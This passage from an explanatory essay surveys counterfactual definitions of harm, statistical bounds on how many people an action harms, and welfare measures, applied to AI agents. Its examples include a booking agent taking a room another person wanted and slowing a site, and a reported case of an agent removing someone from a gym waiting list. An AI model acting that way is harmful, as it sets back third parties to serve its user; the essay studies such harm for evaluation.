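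Carlson argues in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that adding a "rather than" does not fix the definition. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose instead that an event harms someone by having a negative influence on their wellbeing. Philosophers also continue to defend the concept of harm against Bradley, as in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025).

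Northcott's reply is enough to start judging agents. "The agent cost Chloe $30 compared with her getting the room" is a clear claim, and people can argue about whether it is true. But the reply does not settle which comparison to make, and Bradley's challenge still applies whenever a rule gives harm special weight. For example, a doctor who must "first do no harm" needs to know which losses count as harm and which are only benefits the patient didn't get.

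### A default action

Two groups of researchers have tried to make harm precise enough for software to calculate. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a *default action* that the evaluator chooses. The default can be doing nothing, but it can also be a standard treatment or any other policy. Their formula, written here for a list of possible outcomes, is:

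harm = Σ P(y\*) · max(0, U(default, y\*) − U(actual))

U is the welfare of the person affected. Each y\* is an outcome that the default action might have led to, and P(y\*) is its probability given everything that actually happened. For each y\*, the evaluator subtracts the person's actual welfare from the welfare they would have had under y\*. The "max" turns negative results into zero, so outcomes worse for the person than what actually happened add nothing to the harm. They count towards the *benefit*, which has the same formula with the two U terms swapped.

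Each possible difference in welfare is either a benefit or a harm, so subtracting one from the other gives back the plain difference. Averaging over everything that might happen gives an identity:

change in expected utility = expected benefit − expected harm

Here "expected" means the average weighted by probability, and "utility" is a number that stands for welfare. By this identity, the ordinary goal of maximising expected utility gives a harm no more weight than a benefit of the same size. An agent with that goal is indifferent between an action with a benefit of 30 and no harm and one with a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10.

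To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its goal:

V = U − λh

Here h is the harm, λ (lambda) is the agent's *harm aversion*, and V is the *harm-penalised utility*. U already includes the harm once, so the penalty makes harm count 1 + λ times as much as an equal benefit. If λ is 2, the agent needs more than three dollars of expected benefit to justify each dollar of expected harm.

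The choice of default matters more once λ is above zero. When λ is zero, changing the default changes every action's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A positive λ penalises only losses relative to the default, so two evaluators who agree on the facts and on λ can rank the same actions differently if they choose different defaults.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the penalty with the example of an investment assistant. Alice has invested $80. Her expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100, so there is about a 16% chance that her return is below zero. Her assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

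| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
| Expected return minus a penalty for variance | Chooses a smaller multiple as the penalty rises, then cancels the investment |
| Expected return minus λ times expected harm | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 12, and otherwise makes the clever trade |

The second assistant never makes the clever trade, however large its penalty, even though the trade can only help Alice. A variance penalty attributes all the market's ups and downs to the assistant. The trade leaves those ups and downs in place, so a cautious assistant prefers to cancel, which costs Alice $20 on average compared with leaving her money alone. The third assistant is penalized only for losses that Alice would not have had otherwise, so it incurs no penalty for the trade.

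The example also shows that mild harm aversion may change very little. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158 and an expected benefit of about $2,058, or 13 times as much. An assistant that weighted harm ten times as heavily as benefit would still take the gamble, even though Alice would lose $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100.

In other cases, giving up a little benefit avoids most of the harm. Richens and colleagues used clinical trial data to model doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, counting harm relative to a zero dose. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90% but the drug's average effect by only 2%.

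They also prove that goals based only on actions and their outcomes cannot reliably avoid needless harm. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the user and done less harm. For any goal based only on actions and outcomes, the link between the two can change in a way that leads the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if developers retrain it after the change. The proof requires at least two alternatives to the default and a user who cares about outcomes as well as actions. Completion scores for agents are based only on actions and outcomes. But the theorem shows only that such a change is possible, not how often one occurs.

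Using a default action as the baseline easily resolves the golf clubs example. If Batman's default is to keep the clubs, keeping them causes no harm. If he is a shop assistant and Robin has already paid for them, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms Robin.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption with an extra step, in which the evaluator can block some of an action's effects, for instance by assuming that Dan's agent would still not have intervened. Under that assumption, Ana's agent harmed Chloe by the full $30, whereas without it the agent did not harm her at all.

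They give two cases to show why both calculations are useful. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to say the thief harmed his victim and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that the first judgement is about the direct effect and the second about the total effect. Beckers and colleagues object that evaluators who can choose which effects to block have too much freedom to get the answer they want.

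### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, which is a level of welfare and not an action. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they calculate harm as:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Here u is the person's actual welfare, u′ is their welfare under an alternative, and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the evaluator uses the one that gives the largest harm.

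In one of their examples, a diner's meal comes to $100 in a place where the customary tip is $20. She has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. If the waiter's welfare is measured in dollars, the harm is min(20, 5) − 1 = $4. The calculation uses $5 instead of $20 because $5 is the most she could have left. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is min(20, 30) − 20 = 0, because the waiter received the default even though she could have left more.

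The formula applies only if the action caused the outcome. Under the usual test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, but this test fails when there is preemption. Beckers and colleagues use a fuller test, in which the evaluator can hold some actual facts fixed. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball did not kill him. If that stays fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, Dan's agent did not get the room. If that stays fixed, Chloe would have gotten it without Ana's agent.

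Richens and colleagues reply that this test counts too much as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. A sniper then shoots the soldier dead. Had the officer tried to help, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But the second sniper did not in fact shoot, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have worked. By this test, therefore, the officer harmed the soldier.

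Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to using a default action as the baseline. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply good conduct, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. This answers the example, but evaluators must still use their own judgement to choose the default.

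People may also disagree about what the alternatives were. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Bob's self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring Bob. The manufacturer says the only other option was a worse crash. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, both can agree the car harmed him, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

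### Two treatments with the same cure rate

Both groups apply their definitions to an example in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first.

Richens and colleagues assume that three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half the patients would recover without treatment, 40% do not respond to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. These traits divide 100 typical patients into six groups.

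| Patients | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover anyway, no allergy | 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| Would recover anyway, allergy | 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| Respond to Treatment 1, no allergy | 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| Respond to Treatment 1, allergy | 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| Do not respond to Treatment 1, no allergy | 16 | Die | Die | Live |
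| Do not respond to Treatment 1, allergy | 4 | Die | Die | Die |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default. Out of 100 patients, 20 die under Treatment 1, but all of them would have died anyway, so it harms nobody. Under Treatment 2, 20 also die, but ten of them would have recovered without it, so it harms ten. Each treatment saves 30 more people than no treatment, which equals the number it benefits minus the number it harms. Treatment 1 benefits 30 and harms none, while Treatment 2 benefits 40 and harms ten.

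Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and consider every alternative. Of every 100 patients given Treatment 1, 20 die. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them, and the other four would have died whatever the doctor did, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because it directly kills every patient who dies after taking it.

The last four patients in the table would have died under any option, so their deaths would not count as harm from Treatment 2 under the usual test of causation. Treatment 2 would then harm only the ten patients who would have recovered anyway and the six whom Treatment 1 would have saved, or 16%, the same as Treatment 1. Under the fuller test, the last four also count, because the drug killed them before the disease could. Without that test, comparing with every alternative would not explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1.

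Beckers and colleagues object to a "no treatment" default because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. If Treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor trying to minimise harm would treat nobody and let half the patients die.

The objection works against anyone who only minimises harm. Richens and colleagues recommend maximising U − λh, which also counts the lives saved. With one point for each survivor, Treatment 2 scores 80 − 10λ and no treatment scores 50. So treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3, which means the doctor gives a death caused by the drug more than four times the weight of a life saved. Richens and colleagues can also change the default, so that a doctor who has a duty to give Treatment 1 but gives nothing harms the 30 patients it would have saved.

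Comparing with every alternative also has a drawback. It counts 16 patients as harmed by Treatment 1 because a different drug would have suited them better, even if no doctor could have known which patients they were. This is reasonable when looking for better treatments, but harsh when the aim is to judge a doctor. Statisticians also disagree about whether counterfactual harm should guide medical decisions, partly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

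### Three baselines for Ana's booking

The original figures, which add up to +$40, compare the outcome with Chloe getting the room. This baseline suits an evaluator who wants to know what would have happened if Ana had not tried to book at all.

But Ana wanted a room, and without an agent she would probably have searched for one herself. Suppose she would have had an even chance of beating Chloe to it. Half the time, Ana would have got the room anyway and the agent changed nothing for her, Ben or Chloe, so their average changes are half as large. The users' loss stays at $10, assuming that a person searching by hand would not have slowed the site. The sum is now 30 + 10 − 15 − 10 = +$15. It falls by more than half because the users' loss is not halved.

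These figures also leave out the evening of searching that the agent may have saved Ana. Chloe's $15 is also an average. She lost either $30 or nothing, depending on who would have clicked first, and nobody can find out which.

The third baseline is what people had a right to. If no one has a claim to a room before booking it, Chloe's default is having no room. If having no room is worth $0 to her and this room is worth $30, her harm under the formula from Beckers and colleagues is max(0, min(0, 30) − 0) = 0. The agent caused her to miss the room, but she ended up no worse off than she was entitled to be. The other users were arguably entitled to a site running at normal speed, so their $10 harm remains.

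| Baseline | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Other users | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe gets the room | +$60 | +$20 | −$30 | −$10 | +$40 |
| Ana books by hand, with an even chance | +$30 | +$10 | −$15 | −$10 | +$15 |
| No one has a claim before booking | – | – | No harm | $10 harm | – |

The last row has no sum because a default based on rights can show whether Chloe has a complaint, but not whether the booking did more good than harm overall. Ana's $60 and Ben's $20 are gains compared with Chloe getting the room. Adding them to a zero for Chloe would mix two baselines and give +$70, the same mistake as deleting her row.

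Courts face a choice similar to the one between the first two baselines. Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, asks whether someone who broke the law should pay for all the damage they did, or only for the part they could not have caused legally. Ana was free to book the room by hand before Chloe did. If the site bans automated bookings, one could argue that her agent owes Chloe the whole $30, or only the $15 due to the better odds it gave Ana.

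Booking by hand is usually the best main baseline for judging an agent, because it separates what the agent changed from what its user would have done anyway. It is also the hardest to estimate, because the real probability would have to come from data, whereas the even chance in this example is invented. The first baseline is easier to apply, but using it means blaming the agent for competition that would have existed without it.

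The rights-based baseline is most useful as a separate check for serious wrongs. In the gym waiting list story, the person whom the agent reportedly removed already had a place, and their default was to keep it. The agent therefore harmed them in a way that it would not have harmed someone who was merely slower to sign up. But the check is only as fair as the rules it relies on. If a site's rules give every room to the fastest bidder, people who search by hand can lose every time and never count as harmed.

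## Estimating how many people an action harms

A single booking cannot show whether Chloe would have got the room if Ana had searched by hand. Records of many people show more, but even excellent records usually give only a range for the number of people an action harmed.

### What a perfect trial cannot show

Suppose a shop uses a *randomised trial* to test an agent that handles refund requests. The shop assigns each customer at random to the agent or a member of staff. Staff give 60% of their customers the refund they are owed, and the agent gives it to 70%. If the trial is large, the two groups of customers will be alike on average, so the shop can attribute the ten-point gain to the agent.

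Many customers can be worse off despite that gain. Of every hundred customers, the agent may have served all 60 whom staff would have served, plus ten more. Or it may have served 40 whom staff would have failed, and failed 30 whom staff would have served. To distinguish these cases, the shop would have to know how each customer would have fared with both the agent and staff, but each customer asked for the refund only once. A bigger trial would measure the 60% and the 70% more precisely, but it would not show how many customers would have been satisfied with either.

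The trial sets an upper limit on the *fraction harmed*, the share of people who would get a good result without the agent and a bad one with it. Let p₀ be the share who get a good result without the agent and p₁ the share who get one with it. The fraction harmed cannot exceed p₀, because everyone harmed would do well without the agent, and it cannot exceed 1 − p₁, because everyone harmed would do badly with it.

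The lower limit comes from the average gain, p₁ − p₀, which equals the fraction helped minus the fraction harmed. Since the fraction helped is at least zero, the fraction harmed is at least p₀ − p₁. Together:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For the shop, the lower limit is max(0, 0.6 − 0.7) = 0 and the upper limit is min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.3, so between 0% and 30% of customers may be worse off with the agent. The table shows three populations of 100 customers that would all produce the same trial results.

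| Customers | Least harm | Unrelated results | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Do well only with the agent (helped) | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Do well only with staff (harmed) | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Do badly either way | 30 | 12 | 0 |

In the middle column, a customer's result with staff doesn't help predict their result with the agent. The trial supports this assumption no better than the other two, though it may look like a neutral guess.

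The range is narrow when one of the results is nearly certain. If the agent satisfied 98% of customers, at most 2% could be worse off with it, however many the staff satisfied.

### Using what is known about people

Calculating the limits separately for groups of similar people and then averaging them gives a narrower range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how to do this with many characteristics at once and proves that no other method can get a narrower range from the same information.

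Suppose half of the shop's requests arrive at night, when few staff are on duty.

| Requests | Good result with staff | Good result with the agent | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Night | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |
| All | 60% | 70% | 5% to 25% |

The overall success rates are the same as before, but the shop now knows that the agent fails at least 5% of customers whom staff would have served. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrank from 0–50% to a single value, 25%, as the information about people predicted their results better. Real data seldom narrow the range that far, because it reaches a single value only if, in every group, the result under at least one option is certain.

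Kallus also reanalysed a French trial in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better on average than private, so a government might switch to it, especially if it were cheaper. The lower limit on the fraction harmed by the switch was zero when calculated without information about the participants, but above zero when their background characteristics were included, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have left some people unemployed who would have found work with private counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

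The method cannot identify the individuals who were harmed. Kallus suggests looking first at groups whose average result gets worse, such as the shop's daytime customers. The shop could send daytime requests to staff and nighttime requests to the agent, which would raise the success rate to 75%. Up to 15% of customers, all of whom write at night, might still be worse off than with staff.

These calculations assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's result. That is reasonable for refunds but wrong for Ana's booking. If a site gave agents to half its users, some of the other half would lose rooms to those agents, and comparing the two halves would make these losses look like a benefit of having an agent. The site would do better to allow agents on some nights and ban them on others, choosing the nights at random.

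### Harm by different routes

An action can hurt people in one way while helping them in another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen et al., 2026) splits the fraction of people harmed according to whether the harm passes through an intermediate factor. For example, a drug may act on the disease and also cause toxic side effects. The drug harms a patient *directly* if they would be worse off with it even if their toxicity stayed at the level it would have been without the drug. It harms them *indirectly* if the change in toxicity makes them worse off.

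The two fractions do not add up to the total fraction harmed. Suppose the direct effect harms half the patients, and the change in toxicity reverses that harm. The other half benefit from the direct effect but lose that benefit to the change in toxicity. Each route harms 50% of patients, yet nobody ends up worse off than without the drug.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier research had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer still left between 34% and 48% of adults with worse mental health than they would have had without it. It harmed an estimated 32% to 46% through routes other than neighbourhood poverty, or at least 27% after allowing for sampling error. The estimate for harm through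 neighbourhood poverty ranged from 4% to 94%, which is too wide to be informative.

The 27% figure calls for some caution. A simpler estimator applied to the same data gave a lower limit of only 12% for the direct routes. Any worsening counts as harm, however slight. Separating the routes also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health, and randomising the vouchers does not guarantee this.

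The distinction is useful for agents because different routes call for different remedies, as with the lost room and the slow site.

### Assuming that nobody loses

The shop could avoid ranges by assuming that its agent never turns a good result into a bad one. Statisticians call this kind of assumption *monotonicity*, because it means that the action moves everyone's result in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. The fraction harmed is then zero, and the agent helped exactly 10% of customers. If the shop instead assumed that an action never helps anyone, the fraction harmed would be exactly p₀ − p₁.

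A trial can sometimes refute monotonicity but can never confirm it, because that would require observing both results for the same person. The agent's success rate with daytime customers is ten points below the staff's, so the agent must have made some of those customers worse off.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use a more plausible version. They study systems that narrow the possible answers to a question to a shortlist, from which a human expert must choose. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have answered correctly alone answers incorrectly with the shortlist. This can happen because the shortlist omits the right answer, or because the expert picks a wrong answer even though the right one is listed.

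Their stronger assumption is that shortening the list never turns a success into a failure as long as the right answer stays on it, which rules out the second possibility. The harm is then how often experts are right on their own and the list leaves out the right answer. Researchers can count this before anyone uses the system. But they cannot check the assumption, because it compares how one expert would answer the same question with two different lists.

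A weaker assumption is that experts' success *rate* is at least as high with the shorter list, provided the list contains the right answer. An experiment can test this assumption, but the assumption gives only a range for the harm, which Straitouri and colleagues found was often wide.

In a test where people labelled distorted photographs, every system that shortened the list did some harm under the stronger assumption. The systems that made people most accurate exceeded the 1% cap on harm, so a developer who reported only accuracy would have chosen a system that broke the cap.

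### The dispute over using these estimates

Most of the argument over whether decision-makers should use the fraction harmed concerns medicine.

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that the number of people harmed matters even when the average effect is zero. They imagine a trial in which the death rate is 10% with or without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A health ministry might not care which, but a patient who wanted the drug only for pain relief would.

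Their main example shows how survey data can supplement a trial. In the trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. The survey covers people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of every 100 men, 70 take it, of whom 49 survive, and 30 avoid it, of whom 21 survive.

The 21 men who avoided the drug and survived account for every man who survives without it in the trial, so the 70 who chose it would all have died untreated. Likewise, the 49 men who chose the drug and survived account for every man who survives with it, so those who avoided it would all have died if treated. The same reasoning works for women, who have different survival rates in the survey.

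| Group | Number | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who avoid it | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who choose the drug | 70 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who avoid it | 30 | 30 | 21 |

If doctors gave the drug to everyone, it would save 49 and kill 21 of every 100 men, and save 28 and kill none of every 100 women. Researchers could not have found this difference from the trial alone. The reasoning holds only if the survey and the trial cover the same population and people respond to the drug the same way in both.

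Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". If doctors give each patient the treatment with the higher recovery rate among similar patients, more patients will recover than under any other rule based on the same information. Fewer will recover whenever an estimate of harm changes the decision. Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is usually any fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, and even if there is, nobody can observe it. From the trial alone, the fraction harmed could be anywhere between 0 and 21%, and they consider the conditions for an exact figure very unusual.

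Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare the counterfactual account of harm with one in which a doctor does harm by choosing a treatment with worse expected results, given what is known about the patient. They endorse neither but argue that medical practice often follows the second. For example, doctors may choose either of two treatments with equal average results, even though some patients would have done better on the treatment not chosen.

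They also show that penalising counterfactual harm will, in general, lead to more deaths. Suppose a doctor considering the imaginary drug cannot tell which men would have avoided it, and counts each death it causes three times as heavily as each death it prevents. For every 100 men, the drug prevents 49 deaths and causes 21, so it scores 49 − 3 × 21 = −14. The doctor therefore withholds it, and 21 men survive instead of 49.

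Supporters can reply that this is the intended result, because killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, except in extreme cases, no patient will ever learn which group they belonged to, so nobody can check whether such a policy achieved its aim. When the data give only a range, doctors also need a rule for choosing within it, such as guarding against the worst case or minimising the largest possible regret. These rules can lead to different treatments no matter how much data the doctors have.

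Mueller and Pearl objected that decisions based only on averages would miss the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the survey also records which treatment people wanted. Among men who would avoid the drug, treatment lowers survival from 70% to zero, so comparing averages within that group also reveals the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same combined data, either both methods show that a treatment harms somebody or neither does. They do not prove that the methods agree on how many people are harmed or how much weight the harm deserves.

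Another objection is that penalising harm is irrational. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette and can choose a gun with a one in six chance of death or one with a one in seven chance. If the two results are independent, there is about a 14% chance that the safer gun spares a player the other would have killed, and about a 12% chance that it kills a player the other would have spared. Someone following a rule that gives these rescues half the weight of these deaths would choose the more dangerous gun.

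Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in other settings. Suppose cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences meet the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the preferences cover what would have happened under every option as well as what did happen. The preferences can appear inconsistent if one looks only at actual outcomes.

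This answers the charge of incoherence but does not make the estimates more certain. The 12% depends on assuming that the two results are independent. Without that assumption, bail could cause the rearrest of anywhere from 0 to 14% of defendants.

Relying on overall averages is harder to justify for agents than in medicine. A patient who does not know how they will respond has good reason to want the treatment with the best odds. Chloe has no such reason to accept Ana's agent, because she bears the risk while Ana gets the room. Evaluators should therefore compare averages separately for principals, counterparties and third parties before estimating a fraction harmed. If people who search by hand do worse on average when agents are allowed, agents must harm some of them.

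### Replaying the same task

In a simulator, an evaluator can observe how the same customer fares both with and without the agent, whereas no medical trial can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The evaluator can save the state of a simulated shop, let the agent handle a request, then restore the saved state and have simulated staff handle the same request. Comparing the two results for every customer shows how many were worse off with the agent and who they were. Dawid and Senn accept that both results may be knowable in a fully deterministic and completely understood system, and a simulator can come close to being one.

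The number of people an agent appears to harm can depend on how the simulator handles chance. Suppose luck alone decides whether a simulated customer gets a refund, with a 60% chance from staff and a 70% chance from the agent. If the simulator draws a new random number between 0 and 1 for each run, about 18% of customers will get a refund from staff but not from the agent. If it uses the same number in both runs, and the customer gets a refund whenever the number is below 0.6 with staff or below 0.7 with the agent, no customers will. Both methods produce the correct refund rates.

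Researchers who work from records of real events face a similar choice. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method that takes a recorded series of decisions and searches for a version, with only a few actions changed, that could have turned out better. The researchers tested it partly on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. They have to assume a particular causal model to work out how chance would have played out in the altered version.

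*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a more limited way to investigate harmful decisions recorded in an algorithm's logs. It considers only alternatives close to the recorded events, so investigators don't have to simulate what would have followed from a very different past. This can help explain why an algorithm made a decision, but not what would have happened to a bystander if the algorithm had decided differently.

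An agent may also behave differently outside the simulator. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even a competent agent's behaviour in one environment only partly determines what it will do in another. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models would explain everything the AI has done so far but lead it to choose different treatments for the new patients.

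The simulated agent can be the same software that customers will use, but the simulated people may be less realistic. Whether a simulated Chloe would have got the room depends on how quickly the designers made her click. Comparing the simulator with a real trial is only a partial check. A simulated shop could reproduce the 60% and 70% success rates and still give the wrong number of people harmed, because those rates are consistent with the agent harming anywhere from 0 to 30 customers in a hundred. Matching the rates for daytime and night requests separately is a stricter test, since it rules out any simulator in which the agent harms fewer than 5% of customers or more than 25%.

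## What is measured: money, health, reported wellbeing and AI ratings

In the refund example, it was easy to say who was worse off, because each customer either got the refund or didn't. Ana's booking affected people in different ways: Chloe lost a room, the site's other users lost time, and Ben gained money. To weigh these effects against each other, an evaluator needs a measure of welfare that covers all of them. The figures so far have provisionally used dollars.

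Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and each common measure fits some of their answers better than others.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | Idea of welfare behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay or accept | The most a person would pay to get something, or the least they would take to give it up | Getting what one wants, as far as money can express it |
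| Satisfied preferences | Which outcome a person would choose | Getting what one wants |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Time alive, weighted by state of health | Health is good for people in itself |
| Life satisfaction | A person's answer on a scale from 0 to 10 | Judging one's own life to be going well |
| Capabilities | What a person is able to do and be | Real freedom is good for people in itself |

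### Willingness to pay

Chloe's $30 is the most she would pay, on top of the room's price, to get the room. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual officials use to judge spending proposals, tells them to start from market prices. Where there is no price, or it is misleading, they can infer a value from behaviour. For example, they can compare the prices of houses near parks with those of similar houses elsewhere, or add up what visitors spend travelling to a free park. They should only ask people what they would pay when there are no robust data on what people do.

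Each method has weaknesses. A price leaves out harm to outsiders, such as the slow site. Behaviour reveals a value only if the evaluator can rule out other explanations. For example, houses near parks may cost more partly because they are also near better schools. People who answer surveys may exaggerate to influence the result. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the *Green Book* from the UK's finance ministry, adds that using prices, behaviour or surveys of this kind means assuming that people are well informed and can predict what will be good for them.

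Willingness to pay also depends on how much money someone has. Chloe might offer less than Ana for a room she needs more.

### Getting the room or giving it up

Suppose Chloe would pay $30 to get the room but would want $90 to give it up once it was hers. The $90 is her *willingness to accept*.

| How Chloe's loss is valued | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Other users | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she would pay to get the room | +$60 | +$20 | −$30 | −$10 | +$40 |
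| What she would want to give it up | +$60 | +$20 | −$90 | −$10 | −$20 |

The agent made the same booking in both rows, but the net effect is beneficial in one and harmful in the other.

Economists expect some gap between the two figures, because paying for the room would leave Chloe slightly poorer and selling it would leave her slightly richer. In HM Treasury's formulas for large changes in welfare, a 1% rise in income is assumed to add the same amount to anyone's life satisfaction. On that assumption, someone with income M who would pay w to get something would want M × w / (M − w) to give it up. For Chloe, that is 20,000 × 30 / 19,970, or about $30.05, so the change in her income explains about five cents of the $60 gap. The gap can be wider when nothing can replace what was lost, which may be true of the last room in town.

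Experiments have found large gaps even for things that are easy to replace. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and let them trade with others who had none. Owners typically asked about twice as much as the others would pay. The researchers attributed this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported that the gap disappeared when people received training and practice before naming their prices, which suggests that some of the gap came from people misunderstanding the task.

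If losing a room she already had would upset Chloe three times as much as never getting it, then $90 measures a real loss. If she named $90 because sellers usually start high, the figure exaggerates her loss. A more ordinary possibility is that she bought a train ticket after booking the room, so giving up the room would waste the ticket too. Both figures would then be correct because they would measure different losses.

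HM Treasury generally prefers the sum that would leave a person as well off as before the change, because people have a right to the status quo in its view. For a loss, this sum is the person's willingness to accept, meaning the least they would take as compensation. Chloe never had the room, so $30 fits her case better. The gym-goer whom the agent reportedly removed from the waiting list had a place on it, so an evaluator should ask how much that person would have wanted for giving it up.

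The gap also weakens Coase's argument that, when bargaining costs nothing, who starts with the right to the room doesn't affect who ends up with it. If Chloe had the right, Ana would have to pay her at least $90 for a room worth $60 to Ana, so Chloe would keep it. If Ana had the right, Chloe's $30 would not be enough to buy it from her, so Ana would keep it.

An evaluator may not need to know exactly how much Chloe loses. The *Green Book* advises officials to calculate *switching values*, the values at which an assumption would reverse the verdict. Ana, Ben and the other users gain $70 between them, so the booking does more harm than good only if Chloe loses more than $70.

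### Preferences without prices

An evaluator can also leave money out and record which outcome each person would choose. This avoids giving more influence to people who can afford to pay more, but it produces only a ranking. The ranking can show that Chloe would rather have the room than not, but it can't show how much she would mind losing it.

Choices between gambles can provide the missing amounts. Suppose having no room scores 0 for Chloe and having this room scores 1. If she is indifferent between getting a worse room for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of this room and a 60% chance of no room, the worse room scores 0.4. The "utility" in formulas for expected utility is usually a score of this kind. Each person has their own scale, and putting two people on the same scale is a separate problem.

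People are not always better off when they get what they want. Ana may want a room because she has not heard that the street outside is being dug up all night. Some wishes also have little to do with the wisher's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers years later, the wish comes true, but it is hard to see how this makes the wisher better off.

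The usual fix is to count only what people would want for their own lives if they were well informed. But nobody can observe those preferences, so the evaluator has to guess them and may overrule what the person said.

### Years in good health

A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is one year in full health. To count QALYs, an evaluator multiplies the years a person spends in a state of health by that state's weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Researchers usually get the weights from surveys. If respondents consider ten years with a condition just as good as seven years in full health, the condition's weight is 0.7.

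Suppose an agent takes the last appointment at a clinic for its user, and another patient has to wait four more weeks for a treatment that would raise their health weight from 0.7 to 0.9. The patient loses 0.2 × 28 days, or 5.6 days of full health. This measure is useful for comparing very different illnesses.

Nobody's health changes in Ana's booking, so an evaluator should report that QALYs do not apply instead of entering a zero for Chloe.

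The weights also depend on who answers the survey. Healthy people often rate a condition as worse than people living with it do, perhaps because healthy people don't foresee how they would adapt. So although QALYs treat health as good in itself, in practice they rely on people's preferences and carry the same risk of error.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The UK's Office for National Statistics measures wellbeing by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. The questions about yesterday suit the view that welfare consists of feeling good, while the satisfaction question lets people judge their lives by their own standards.

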